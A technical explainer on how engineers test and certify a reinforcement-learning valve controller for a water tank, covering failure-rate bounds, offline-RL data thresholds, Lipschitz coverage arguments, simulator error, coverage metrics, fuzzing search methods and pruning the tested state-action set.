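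Pooled results do not show how reliable any particular combination is. A combination that fails 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 of its trials. If the tank spends half its time in that state, a run includes about 500 visits to it and has about a 78% chance of failing. Testers should therefore give common combinations more trials. When tests do not match real use, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes modelling how often each class of situation occurs and re-weighting the test results accordingly.

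Testing complete runs takes far less time than establishing a strong guarantee for every combination separately. With separate guarantees, keeping the summed risk of a 1,000-step run below 1% requires a failure rate below one in 100,000 for each combination, and therefore about 300,000 clean trials of each. If a trial lasts an hour, testing all 200 combinations one after another would take nearly 7,000 years. With one step per minute, 300 clean runs of 1,000 steps take about seven months and give the same 1% bound, as long as the runs resemble those in real use.

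Researchers on automated driving face a similar choice between testing selected scenarios and driving many miles. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) finds that neither is better in general, and that the choice depends partly on whether a fault appears in many scenarios or only one. It seems sensible to test the restricted controller both ways, because complete runs give the failure rate of the whole system, and the counts for single combinations determine which ones the monitor allows.

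All of these figures assume independent trials and a constant failure probability, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes of the underlying model. A thousand trials in one dry week, with much the same inflow each day, may provide little more evidence than a handful. The framework also describes a Bayesian estimate, which treats all failure rates as equally likely before testing and gives an average failure rate of (f + 1)/(n + 2) afterwards. This average is one half for an untried combination, one third after a single pass and about 0.1% after 1,000 passes. It is a best guess, so it can't replace the upper bound in a safety argument.

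### Counting rules in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning computes a policy from a fixed set of records, without trying anything new on the plant. Its researchers have long had to decide when the records about a combination are good enough, and their answers are the closest precedent for choosing N.

The method in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, known as SPIBB, copies the old policy wherever a combination has too few records. In theory, the threshold for the tank is about 48 million records. But *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used a threshold of 10 in its experiments because that seemed to offer the best compromise. Such low thresholds can work well on average. The original SPIBB experiments repeated the whole procedure 100,000 times on various small test problems, and the method beat its competitors both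 on average and in the worst 1% of runs. However, these results concern reward, and they don't justify setting N to 10 for safety, since ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, quote a tighter formula that would reduce the tank's requirement roughly eightfold. They also propose pooling records from combinations that share the same source of randomness. If the tank's only randomness is the inflow, which the valve cannot influence, its 1,000 combinations fall into 10 groups of 100, one for each inflow band, and a record of one combination counts for its whole group. Together, the tighter formula and pooling would reduce the requirement to about 60,000 visits per combination. Engineers could pool safety trials in the same way, but they would have to know that the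 randomness is the same across each group. A valve that sticks only at setting 2, for example, would make the pooled count wrong.

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy closer to the restricted controller. It acts only on combinations with at least N records and an estimated benefit over existing practice, and otherwise returns an explicit instruction to defer, for example to a doctor. The guarantee depends on N and does not weaken as the number of states grows. The method can also count nearby states, within a chosen radius, as the same state.

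SPIBB also guards only against doing worse than the old policy, which may itself be unsafe. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) add a safety guarantee in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They use the records to calculate a range for the probability of each possible next state, assume the worst value in each range, and prohibit actions that could then lead to an unsafe state too often. In most of their experiments on four test problems, this prevented unsafe policies and improved performance. The ranges are wide, though. If 1,000 records of a combination include no overflow, the paper's formula still allows an overflow probability of about 4%, compared with 0.3% under the 3/n rule. Covering all transitions at once requires widening the ranges further. The researchers mention that tighter statistical methods exist. Engineers also have to specify which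 states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

SPIBB's threshold is still used. For instance, *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) applies it to training policies that play against one another.

Batch-constrained Q-learning sets its boundary by similarity instead of counting. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) introduced it in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* after an experiment with a simulated hopping robot. They trained two copies of the same algorithm on the same records. The copy that collected the records learned to hop, but the copy that only trained on them did much worse because of what they call extrapolation error. It gave unrealistically high values to actions missing from the records and selected those actions, but never tried them, so nothing corrected the values. Their remedy is a second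 network that proposes only actions resembling those in the records for the current state. The policy then chooses the proposed action with the highest estimated value.

Both methods prevent a policy from relying on combinations without data, but neither produces a tested set. Batch-constrained Q-learning requires only that an action resemble a recorded one, even if the recorded action was rare or ended badly. One recorded flood would be enough to make the action that caused it a candidate, although its low estimated value should then count against it. According to *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026), it is still common to steer policies towards actions that the data supports, either by constraining the policy directly or by lowering the value estimates of unsupported actions.

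### From points to regions

If the sensors report the water level in millimetres, the controller will rarely encounter the same state twice, and a monitor that allows only exact matches with tested combinations would block nearly every action. Engineers therefore need a reason to believe that a test at 120 cm is also evidence about what happens at 121 cm.

The usual reason is that safety cannot change too quickly from one state to the next. Let g(x) be the safety margin of a combination x, here the smallest distance between the water and either of its limits during a trial. Suppose that this margin changes by at most L for each unit of distance between combinations, a property called Lipschitz continuity. If a tested combination x had a margin of m, then any other combination x′ at distance d(x, x′) satisfies

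$$g(x') \ge m - L\,d(x,x').$$

The right-hand side is at least zero when the distance is at most m/L, so one test covers a ball of radius m/L around the tested combination. Researchers working on aircraft collision avoidance similarly try to verify whole boxes of states instead of single points.

Suppose a trial starts at 120 cm with valve setting 4, and the water never comes closer than 12 cm to the rim or the bottom. If each centimetre of difference in the starting level changes this margin by at most L = 1.5 cm, the radius is 12/1.5 = 8 cm. The trial then covers starting levels from 112 to 128 cm at the same inflow and valve setting. If every trial had the same margin, 13 such trials would cover a tank two metres deep. But if L is actually 3, the radius is only 4 cm, and a start at 128 cm could end with the water 12 cm over the rim.

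The calculation needs a measured margin, so testers have to record the size of the margin in each trial as well as whether the trial passed. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) give a simple example in which safety depends on one quantity. If people only label combinations as safe or unsafe, everything between the safest-looking failure and the nearest success remains uncertain, even if all the labels are correct. Numerical measurements, even noisy ones, leave a much narrower range uncertain, provided that safety varies linearly with that quantity. In a noisy plant, m should also be a cautious estimate from many trials, since a single trial may have had an unusually large margin.

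This argument is well established in research on safe exploration, where a controller learns without entering dangerous states. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) used it to prove that, with high probability, an exploring controller stays above a safety threshold. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) used it to extend knowledge from known state-action pairs to unseen states. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* still assumes a known L and describes such guarantees as very common. The mathematics is sound, so the difficulty for a real plant is finding L.

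Sangeerth and colleagues consider such assumptions unrestrictive because L can be estimated from data. That is reasonable for a research demonstration, but the steepest slope among the tested points is only a lower limit on L. Suppose trials at 120 and 130 cm leave margins of 12 and 7 cm, which suggests a slope of 0.5. If the policy closes the valve whenever the level is near 125 cm, a trial that passes through that level may flood the tank, and neither test reveals this. Abrupt changes in the plant, such as a pump starting at a certain level, can also make the margin jump, and then no finite L exists.

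For the network, engineers can calculate an upper limit on L by multiplying together the largest amplification in each layer. This limit is safe but often far too high. Five layers that each amplify differences at most threefold give a limit of 243, even if the network as a whole never amplifies differences by nearly that much. If the tank's margin had an L of 243, a margin of 12 cm would cover a radius of half a millimetre.

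The restriction to combinations helps here because the monitor reads the network's actual valve setting, so engineers do not have to predict that the network will give setting 4 at 121 cm. If the network gives setting 2 instead, the trial of setting 4 does not cover that combination, and the monitor blocks it unless other trials do. Sharma and colleagues apply the same rule by making the distance between combinations with different actions infinite. Only the plant's L therefore matters for the first step.

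The network's irregularity matters again in the later steps of a trial, when small differences in level may lead to different valve settings. Even if the settings stay the same, differences can grow with time. If each one-minute step can enlarge a difference by 5%, sixty steps can enlarge it almost nineteenfold, which shrinks the radius from 8 cm to about 4 mm. A shorter trial avoids this growth but may miss harm that takes an hour to develop.

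The number of tests also grows very quickly with the number of measurements. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) reports that the boundary of its safe set grows exponentially with the dimension of the state space. Its method needs constants for both states and actions in advance, and both of its examples have only one dimension. For the simulated vehicle with 48 range readings, dividing each reading into just two intervals would produce about 280 trillion regions to test. The m/L argument is therefore most useful for plants with a few slowly changing measurements, such as the tank.

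### Trials in a simulator

Because physical trials are slow, most of the trials behind K will probably come from a simulator, and we can account for its errors by reducing the margin. If the simulator may overstate the tank's margin by up to e, a simulated margin of m guarantees only m − e on the real tank, and the radius becomes (m − e)/L. With the earlier figures and an error of 3 cm, a simulated trial covers 6 cm on each side instead of 8. If the error is more than 12 cm, the trial covers nothing, and the combination stays out of K no matter how many simulated trials it passed.

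Measuring e still takes physical trials. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) determine a gap between simulator and hardware that holds with a minimum probability. They then add this gap to the simulator's model as uncertainty and verify the controller in simulation, so they need hardware trials only to find the gap. They demonstrate the procedure on two hardware platforms, one of them a four-legged robot.

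One number for the whole plant may be too crude, since a simulator can be accurate at medium water levels and poor near the rim. Sangeerth and colleagues let the gap vary with the state and the action. They choose sample states so that every possible state lies close to one of them, try every action repeatedly at each sample, and fit a function to the differences. They then add an allowance for the distance between samples, which again depends on L, and another for randomness. However, they compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator that they assume is close to reality, so they do not measure the simulator's error against real hardware. Their bound also applies only to the average next state. The water could still overflow occasionally even if the average stays well below the rim, so engineers would need a separate limit on the variation around that average.

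Physical trials can correct a simulator's estimate of how often a controller succeeds overall, without requiring a bound for each state. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number of trials both on a real robot and in simulation, then use the average difference to correct the result of a much larger number of simulated trials. Suppose a controller succeeds in 98% of 10,000 simulated runs, but in 100 paired trials it succeeds 97 times in simulation and 90 times in reality. The corrected estimate is 98 − 7 = 91%, with a margin of error that depends on both sets of trials. This estimate could support a claim about complete runs, but it cannot show that a particular state-action combination belongs in K.

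The savings were also modest. In the paper's experiments with robot arms, simulation replaced 20 to 25% of the physical trials needed for similarly tight bounds. The paper also includes a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. If the tank were similar, a plan that called for 300 physical runs would still need at least 225.

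## Measuring how much has been tested

After the trials, engineers have a list K of tested combinations and will want to know how much of the tank's possible behaviour it covers. Coverage is the fraction of a defined space that they have tested, so it depends on how they define the space as well as on how much they test. Here, a state counts as tested if the policy's action in that state has passed the required number of trials.

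Programmers usually measure coverage as the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests execute, but a neural network has no such branches. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers that adapt the idea to neural networks. Almost nine in ten of the measures it covers use the network's internals, such as the number of neurons the tests activate. These are of little use for building a monitor, which compares states and actions. But the survey also describes a set of measures from 2024 that count states and actions directly, and these are easy to compute for the tank.

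### One test campaign, five measures

Suppose the testers tried the policy in level bands 3 to 18 and inflow bands 1 to 9, and it passed in all 16 × 9 = 144 of these states. They did not test it with a nearly empty tank, a nearly full tank or the heaviest inflow.

State coverage on a grid is the share of cells that the tests have reached:

$$C_{\text{state}} = \frac{\text{tested states}}{\text{all states}} = \frac{144}{200} = 72\%.$$

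Boundary coverage asks whether the tests reached the extremes. With d variables there are 2d extremes, the lowest and highest band of each. The tank has four, and the testers reached only the lowest inflow:

$$C_{\text{boundary}} = \frac{\text{extremes reached}}{2d} = \frac{1}{4} = 25\%.$$

K-multisection coverage divides the range of each variable into K equal sections (this K is just a number, unrelated to the tested set) and counts the sections that the tests reached, one variable at a time. The tank already has 20 level bands and 10 inflow bands, so

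$$C_{\text{multi}} = \frac{16 + 9}{20 + 10} = 83\%.$$

This measure is easy to satisfy because it treats the variables separately. Twenty tests that pair each level band with one inflow band, using every inflow band twice, would score 100% while reaching only a tenth of the states. Those tests might pair high levels only with heavy inflows and low levels only with light ones, so that none covers a nearly empty tank in a storm.

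State-action coverage compares the tested combinations with all possible ones:

$$C_{\text{state-action}} = \frac{\text{tested combinations}}{|S| \times |A|} = \frac{144}{200 \times 5} = 14.4\%.$$

The last measure, combinatorial coverage, lies between counting single variables and counting complete combinations. It is the share of all pairs of values, or all triples, that occur together in at least one test. With the valve setting as a third variable, the tank has 200 pairs of level and inflow (20 × 10), 100 pairs of level and valve setting (20 × 5), and 50 pairs of inflow and valve setting (10 × 5), for a total of 350. If the policy used three valve settings in each tested level band and four in each tested inflow band, the tests included 144 + 48 + 36 = 228 pairs, or 65%.

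Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed much of this last approach for ordinary software. In the failures they analysed, one or two particular values were usually enough to trigger the fault, and none needed more than six. One of the 2024 measures Guo and colleagues describe applies the same idea to the state variables of a reinforcement learning policy.

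| Measure | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| State-action coverage | 144 of 1,000 combinations | 14.4% |
| Boundary coverage | 1 of 4 extremes | 25% |
| Pairs of values, including the valve | 228 of 350 pairs | 65% |
| State coverage | 144 of 200 states | 72% |
| K-multisection coverage | 25 of 30 bands | 83% |

### Choosing the denominator

All five figures describe the same tests. Much of the shortfall in the lowest figure comes from its denominator, which counts every state-action combination, although a deterministic policy can produce only one per state. State-action coverage would therefore reach only 200/1,000 = 20% even if the testers covered every state. In general, the maximum is one divided by the number of actions, so a deterministic policy with 100 possible valve settings could never exceed 1%.

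For a frozen policy, the sensible denominator is therefore the set of combinations the policy can produce, which for the tank is one per state. The other 800 matter if engineers expect to retrain the policy, because a new version may choose some of them. In that case, an operator's records of other valve settings are worth keeping.

*DeepCruiser* (2018), a testing method for networks with a memory, shrinks the denominator further by counting only the internal states that the network visited during training. For the tank, if training visited 120 of the 200 states and the tests reached 108 of those, coverage would be 90%, although the tests reached only 54% of the grid. This leaves out the 80 states that never came up in training, where the policy has had no chance to learn. *DeepCruiser* has a separate measure for states just beyond the trained region, and anyone who quotes the coverage of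 trained states for a safety purpose should quote that measure too.

Sometimes there is no natural denominator at all. *AgentAssay* (2026) deals with AI agents whose states include text, so the number of possible states is infinite. Its formula is

$$C = 1 - e^{-n/\lambda},$$

where n is the number of distinct states observed, after grouping similar ones, and λ is the number that testers expect for this kind of agent. The formula has the reasonable property that each new state adds less than the one before. But if testers expect 200 states and find exactly 200, they get 63%, and if they had expected only 50, the same 200 would give 98%. The result is useful for comparing two test runs with the same λ, but as a percentage it has no clear meaning.

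Engineers may have good reasons to exclude some states. Perhaps the tank can't be full while the inflow is in its lowest band, because the water would already have drained. But this is true only while the valve works. It seems best to fix the denominator before testing starts, give a physical reason for every exclusion, and report the fraction alongside the percentage.

### What happens with more variables

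The tank has two state variables. A reinforcement learning controller that ran real chillers, the machines that cool water for air conditioning, had 50 state variables and 12 action variables. Suppose we divide each of these into only two bands, high and low. The number of cells is

$$2^{62} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{18}.$$

The system produced about 10,000 records a month. Even if every record fell into a new cell, visiting every cell would take about 38 trillion years. The ceiling on state-action coverage also drops, because twelve action variables with two bands each make 4,096 possible actions, so a deterministic policy could cover at most 0.024% of the combinations.

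Two bands are also far too coarse for safety, since a "high" temperature might be anything from warm to dangerous. Finer bands greatly reduce the percentage covered. In *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured the coverage of their automated tests on grids with 5, 10 and 100 bins per variable. For an aircraft collision avoidance system, coverage was 11% with 5 bins, 1.2% with 10 and about 0.0006% with 100. For a game in which three agents have to avoid one another, it fell from 0.059% to about 10<sup>−16</sup>%. A coverage figure therefore means little without the bin width.

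The right bin width depends on the plant. If, by the m/L argument, a test is valid for water levels up to 8 cm away, a bin 16 cm wide with the test in the middle is narrow enough. A wider bin would count as tested some levels that the test does not cover. Engineers can therefore justify wider bins in regions where the safety margin is large.

A common way to avoid the growth in the number of combinations is to reduce the number of dimensions before counting. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that developers rely on random simulation to cover the whole state space, which may leave gaps, especially in high dimensions. It proposes projecting the states onto two dimensions and using the share of the resulting area they occupy as an approximate measure of coverage. The picture is easy to read and can reveal large gaps, since an empty area proves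 that something is missing. But any such projection puts some very different states on top of each other, so an area that looks full may still contain untested states.

Counting pairs also avoids the exponential growth in the number of cells. The 62 chiller variables with two bands each have 1,891 pairs of variables and 4 × 1,891 = 7,564 pairs of values. If testers could set every variable freely, ten well-chosen tests would bring pair coverage to 100%, even though the space has 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> cells.

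How much pair coverage shows depends on how faults arise. In ordinary software, a fault often lies in a branch that runs only when two or three conditions hold, so a test with the right pair of values has a good chance of triggering it. A neural network usually combines all its inputs in every layer, and a bad action may require a particular pattern across dozens of them. NIST's evidence about small numbers of interacting values therefore doesn't automatically apply to neural networks. Pair coverage is an easy way to notice that nobody has ever tested a hot day with a failed pump, but it can't justify adding cells to K, because a test of two values together leaves the other 60 inputs at whatever values they happened to have.

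### Weighting by real use

All the measures so far treat every state as equally important, although most plants spend nearly all their time in a small part of their state space. A chiller never sees the great majority of its 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> cells, since many of its measurements rise and fall together. Engineers can take this into account by weighting each state by the operating distribution. If μ(s) is the share of time that the plant spends in state s, then

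$$C_{\mu} = \sum_{s \text{ tested}} \mu(s).$$

If testers cover 144 of the 200 states, they score 72% on the plain grid. If the tank spends 99% of its time in those states, weighted coverage is 99%. Weighting can also lower the score. Testers who cover 190 states score 95% on the grid, but if the tank spends a fifth of its time in the ten they missed, weighted coverage is only 80%.

Weighted coverage is probably the most useful single figure for the restricted controller, because it estimates how often the monitor will let the policy act. It measures usefulness more than safety. The missing 1% amounts to about 88 hours a year, which are likely to include the storms. Adelard points out that if the data used to build and check a model match normal operation, they contain few unusual events, so it may be right to over-represent those in which a failure would be most dangerous. For the tank,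 engineers could report a second figure that covers only the states from which an overflow is possible within, say, ten minutes.

Calculating C<sub>μ</sub> requires knowing μ, and the rare states are exactly those for which engineers have the least data. A method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which grew out of their wartime codebreaking, estimates the total weight of the states that have never occurred without requiring a list of them. Let n be the number of observations and N<sub>1</sub> the number of cells seen exactly once. Then

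$$P(\text{the next state is new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

Suppose engineers record the tank's state 1,000 times and observe 130 of the grid's 200 states, 12 of them exactly once. The chance that the next observation is one of the 70 unseen states is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%, even though those states make up 35% of the grid.

If the 1,000 observations had arrived in a different order, any one of them could have come last. That last observation would have been new only if its state appeared nowhere else in the records, which is true of 12 of the 1,000.

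The same result follows from a short calculation. If cell i has probability p<sub>i</sub>, it is still unseen after n observations with probability (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>, so the expected chance that the next observation is new is

$$\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n}.$$

The expected number of cells seen exactly once is the sum of n p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n−1</sup>. Dividing this by n gives almost the same expression as the expected total probability of the unseen cells, but with one fewer factor of (1 − p<sub>i</sub>) in each term. The estimate is therefore very slightly too high on average, which is safe because it overstates how much is untested.

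The formula doesn't contain the total number of cells, so it also works for the chiller. If 9,500 of a month's 10,000 records each fell into a cell of their own, the chance that the next record falls into a new cell would be about 95%. A monitor that requires exact matches in this grid would then block almost everything, so engineers would need wider bands, fewer variables or a good argument for extending tests to nearby cells.

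The estimate assumes that the observations are independent draws from the same distribution that the controller will face in use. Plant records violate this assumption, partly because successive readings resemble each other. Suppose the tank is logged every minute, and a half-hour storm takes it through six new states for five minutes each. Each state is logged five times, so none counts as seen exactly once and the storm adds nothing to N<sub>1</sub>, although the estimate should reflect such rare events. Engineers can reduce the problem by keeping only widely spaced readings, perhaps one a day, but a year of records then yields only 365 observations.

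The records may also come from the wrong period. Even a thousand independent readings from a dry year represent only dry years. Holding back some of the data as a check would not reveal the problem because, as Adelard notes, splitting one dataset into training and test data leaves any systematic gap in both halves. The formula also does not apply to states that testers chose deliberately. The policy and the fallback controller may take the tank through different states, so the best records come from running the complete restricted controller.

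N<sub>1</sub>/n is only an estimate, and it is zero whenever every observed state has occurred at least twice, even if new states are still possible. For a safety case, engineers could fix the tested set first and then collect fresh observations. If 1,000 independent observations all fall inside the set, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the chance that a new one falls outside it.

### Searching for untested states and failures

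A controller can take a long time to reach rare states in ordinary operation, so researchers have written programs that search for them in a simulator. This search only works if a program can detect failures. Adelard doubts that testing can be automated for many uses of AI, because a person has to judge each output. Testing is easier to automate for controllers of physical plants, where a sensor can detect, for example, that a tank has overflowed.

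STARLA (2023), one of the better-known early methods, uses a search algorithm to produce sequences of states likely to end in failure. It groups states together when the policy's estimates of each action's reward are similar. A second model, trained on earlier passes and failures, predicts which sequences will fail. STARLA needs access to the policy's internal reward estimates, which a supplier may not provide.

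CureFuzz, a method by He and colleagues, needs no such access. It is a form of fuzzing, a technique from software security in which a program makes small random changes to earlier inputs and checks whether anything crashes. CureFuzz chooses which earlier scenarios to change based on whether the controller earned a low reward, whether a tiny change led to a very different ending, and whether the scenario was unfamiliar. To measure unfamiliarity, it uses two small neural networks. One has random, fixed weights, and the other learns to imitate the first one's output on every state the search encounters. Where the imitation is poor, the search has probably not reached that state before.

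He and colleagues compared CureFuzz with two earlier methods: MDPFuzz, which also combines rewards with a measure of novelty, and G-Model, which trains a generative model to propose scenarios. They ran each method for 12 hours on two self-driving controllers, the aircraft system, the three-agent game and a walking robot, and repeated every experiment five times. CureFuzz found the most crashes in four of the five cases. They then used the crashes to repair the controllers, and a new search found 73% fewer faults. However, repairing a restricted controller this way changes its policy and makes much of K out of date.

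A test suite that can be reused after retraining would reduce that burden. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 policies for each of four simplified Atari games. They generated candidate starting states and let 15 policies play from each one, counting it as a failure if the game ended within ten steps. A state could enter the suite only if at least one policy survived, which showed that the task was possible. Among similar states, they kept the one in which the most policies failed. They then tried the suite on 20 other policies.

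When MDPFuzz supplied the candidates, the new policies failed about 5 to 17 percentage points more often on this suite than on a suite chosen with a single policy. In the game Seaquest, for example, the failure rate rose from 50% to 61%. Selecting for variety raised the average number of distinct observations per test in Space Invaders to about 31, compared with 2.3 when the researchers took the 2,500 hardest states. In Breakout, it lowered the average slightly, from 14.4 to 12.2.

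Depending on the game and the method, between about 40% and 90% of the failures found with a single policy were in states that some other policy could survive. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the other failures were unavoidable for any policy, and they discard these failures as uninformative about the policy being tested. They would be very informative for the restricted controller, because neither the policy nor the fallback controller must ever let the system enter a state in which the tank will overflow whatever the valve does. Engineers should therefore keep a list of such states.

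In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) studied policies that rarely fail, the situation most relevant to safety. They trained four policies to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft, drive a car out of a valley and make a humanoid robot walk. In 100,000 random tests, these failed 226, 164, 56 and 112 times, respectively. Their method, PRT, spreads its tests as widely as possible but starts where a person would expect the task to be hardest, such as at a high initial speed. They repeated each search 20 times and counted the tests needed to find the first failure.

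| Average tests to the first failure | Pole on a cart | Spacecraft | Car in a valley | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | more than 96,000 | 4,008 |

The guided methods often did worse than random testing. On the cart, every successful run earns the same reward, so a search that follows low rewards gets no guidance. In the valley, rewards fall steadily towards the region where the car fails, and MDPFuzz was the fastest method. G-Model concentrated on the wrong places there and found no failure in 19 of its 20 searches of 100,000 tests each. The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, whose designers wanted to find as many failures as possible, not the first one quickly. PRT's lead on the humanoid was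 also not statistically significant against every rival. Still, an engineer whose guided search finds no failures could be badly mistaken in concluding that the policy is sound.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

People often assume that tests with higher coverage find more failures, and some evidence supports this. CureFuzz had the highest coverage of the three methods in all five of He and colleagues' cases and found the most crashes in four. Guo and colleagues report that the study that proposed the 2024 measures found a negative correlation between state coverage and reward, meaning the policy tended to do worse in tests that reached more of the state space. Lin and colleagues' PRT produced the most varied tests and was usually the fastest at finding a failure.

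The full results of He and colleagues point in another direction, however. Each entry here gives coverage on the five-bin grid, followed by the average number of crashes. (For the walking robot, coverage is the share of possible ground types that the tests included.)

| Controller | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, trained by reinforcement learning | 7.3%, 120 | 5.0%, 158 | 8.0%, 295 |
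| Driving, trained by imitation | 6.4%, 86 | 6.7%, 113 | 7.2%, 181 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5.3%, 183 | 6.7%, 138 | 11%, 268 |
| Three-agent game | 0.034%, 52 | 0.021%, 185 | 0.059%, 85 |
| Walking robot | 0.065%, 126 | 0.011%, 281 | 0.42%, 658 |

In the three-agent game, G-Model had the lowest coverage but found more than twice as many crashes as CureFuzz. It concentrated on positions near the edge of the permitted area, where crashes were frequent. Of the two older methods, the one with higher coverage found fewer crashes in four of the five cases. CureFuzz may therefore owe its success to a search that is good at both increasing coverage and finding crashes, rather than to coverage itself. The ranking by coverage also depends on the grid. For the first driving controller, MDPFuzz has higher coverage than G-Model with five bins but lower coverage with ten (1.3% against 1.6%).

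Evidence for measures based on the network's internal activity is weaker still. The survey by Guo and colleagues cites a study that found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the error rate on natural inputs. That study attributed the apparent success of high-coverage tests largely to their designers having searched for inputs that fool the network. The survey concludes that coverage measures often correlate only weakly with finding errors, and that methods based on the network's uncertainty can do better.

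On balance, coverage seems to be a poor guide to where the faults are, though a search that ignores it can miss whole regions. The dispute matters less for the restricted controller than for an ordinary one. If an ordinary controller has 72% coverage, the untested 28% may contain faults that do damage in use. With the restriction, the monitor blocks the policy in untested cells, so low coverage mainly means that the fallback controller acts more often. Faults inside the tested cells remain dangerous, so a search like CureFuzz or PRT would be most valuable there, and engineers could use it to look for faults in each cell of K before relying on that cell.

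### Tests at the boundaries

Software testers usually concentrate on boundary values because they can't test everything. If a hand-written rule opens the valve whenever the level is above band 15, a tester tries bands 15 and 16, because any mistake in the rule is probably there. The same line of code handles bands 5 and 10, so testing both adds little.

Adelard points out that this works only if testers can identify the boundaries and the behaviour between them is predictable, which may not be true of AI components. A network that learned its valve settings has no line of code in which someone wrote "15". It may switch between settings at a dozen places, along irregular curves that depend on both level and inflow. The tank's four corner states could all pass even though the policy closes the valve for no apparent reason in band 12.

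Experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest that boundaries are still a good place to start. With the cart and the spacecraft, many failures formed solid blocks near the edges of the test range, where a person would expect the task to be hardest. These blocks appeared in policies trained with several algorithms, so they probably reflect the task more than the network. But some failures were isolated and far from any expected trouble spot. With the car in the valley, the researchers expected the worst region to be in the middle, but it was to the side. They also cite earlier work in which an agent passed a difficult task and failed an easier one. They did not try to map the humanoid's failures, because testing just two values for each of its 47 input variables would require about 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> tests.

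A pass at the boundary therefore shows little about the interior, although a failure there is useful information. This is a serious objection to approving a whole policy because it passes its edge cases. It is a weaker objection to the restricted controller, where a pass adds to K only the tested combination and any neighbours that an explicit argument supports. If the network unexpectedly closes the valve at a level between two tested ones, the monitor blocks the action. The monitor does not protect against an irregularity in the tank, such as a second inlet that opens only in band 12. Engineers would need to know about the inlet already or find it by testing in that band.

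## Why individually safe actions can still lead out of the tested region

Even if engineers have found all such irregularities, so that every action in K is safe in its own state, the policy can still use these actions to bring the plant to a state for which K contains no action. The fallback controller then has to act, and if nobody knows whether it can handle that state, the tests no longer protect the plant. This is one reason Imrie and colleagues want engineers to analyse sequences of steps rather than single state-action combinations.

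### A tank with five levels

Suppose a smaller tank has levels 1 to 5 and overflows at level 5. A closed valve raises the level by one each minute, and an open valve lowers it by one. Each test lasts one minute. Four combinations have passed: (1, closed), (2, closed), (3, closed) and (3, open). At level 4, a closed valve makes the tank overflow, and nobody has tested an open one.

Closing the valve at level 3 passed its test because level 4 is not an overflow. But K has no action for level 4, so the fallback controller must take over there. This handover would not matter for safety if the fallback were safe in every untested state, but engineers can rarely show that it is.

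A two-minute test might have revealed the problem, but no observation period is long enough to catch every such trap.

### Pruning the tested set

Engineers can remove such actions from K without further testing, as long as they know where each action leads. They delete every combination with a possible next state that has no remaining combination, and repeat this until nothing changes. Starting from K<sub>0</sub> = K, each round computes

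$$K_{i+1} = \{(s,a) \in K_i : \text{every possible next state } s' \text{ has some } a' \text{ with } (s',a') \in K_i\}.$$

For the small tank, the result depends heavily on a single test:

| Combination | Next level | With all four tests | Without the test of (3, open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, closed) | 2 | stays | deleted in round 3 |
| (2, closed) | 3 | stays | deleted in round 2 |
| (3, closed) | 4 | deleted in round 1 | deleted in round 1 |
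| (3, open) | 2 | stays | not in K |

With all four tests, only (3, closed) has to be removed, and the tank can then alternate between levels 2 and 3 forever. Without the test of (3, open), removing (3, closed) leaves no action at level 3. Then (2, closed) must also be removed because it leads to level 3, and (1, closed) because it leads to level 2. The controller is left with nothing it could use indefinitely, even though all three combinations passed their own tests.

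The remaining set is closed under the dynamics, which means that the plant cannot leave it while the controller takes only actions from it. It is also the largest closed subset of K. Every action in a closed subset leads only to states that also have an action in that subset, so no round can delete any of its combinations.

Engineers can also use pruning to decide what to test next. If they open the valve once at level 4 and the level sinks to 3 as expected, then (4, open) enters K and (3, closed) can stay. Many more trials of (3, closed) itself would not have prevented its removal.

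A frozen policy, however, gives only one action at each level. If it always closes the valve at level 3, the monitor blocks that action after pruning, and (3, open) is used only if the fallback controller chooses it. K therefore has to include tests of the fallback's actions as well as the policy's.

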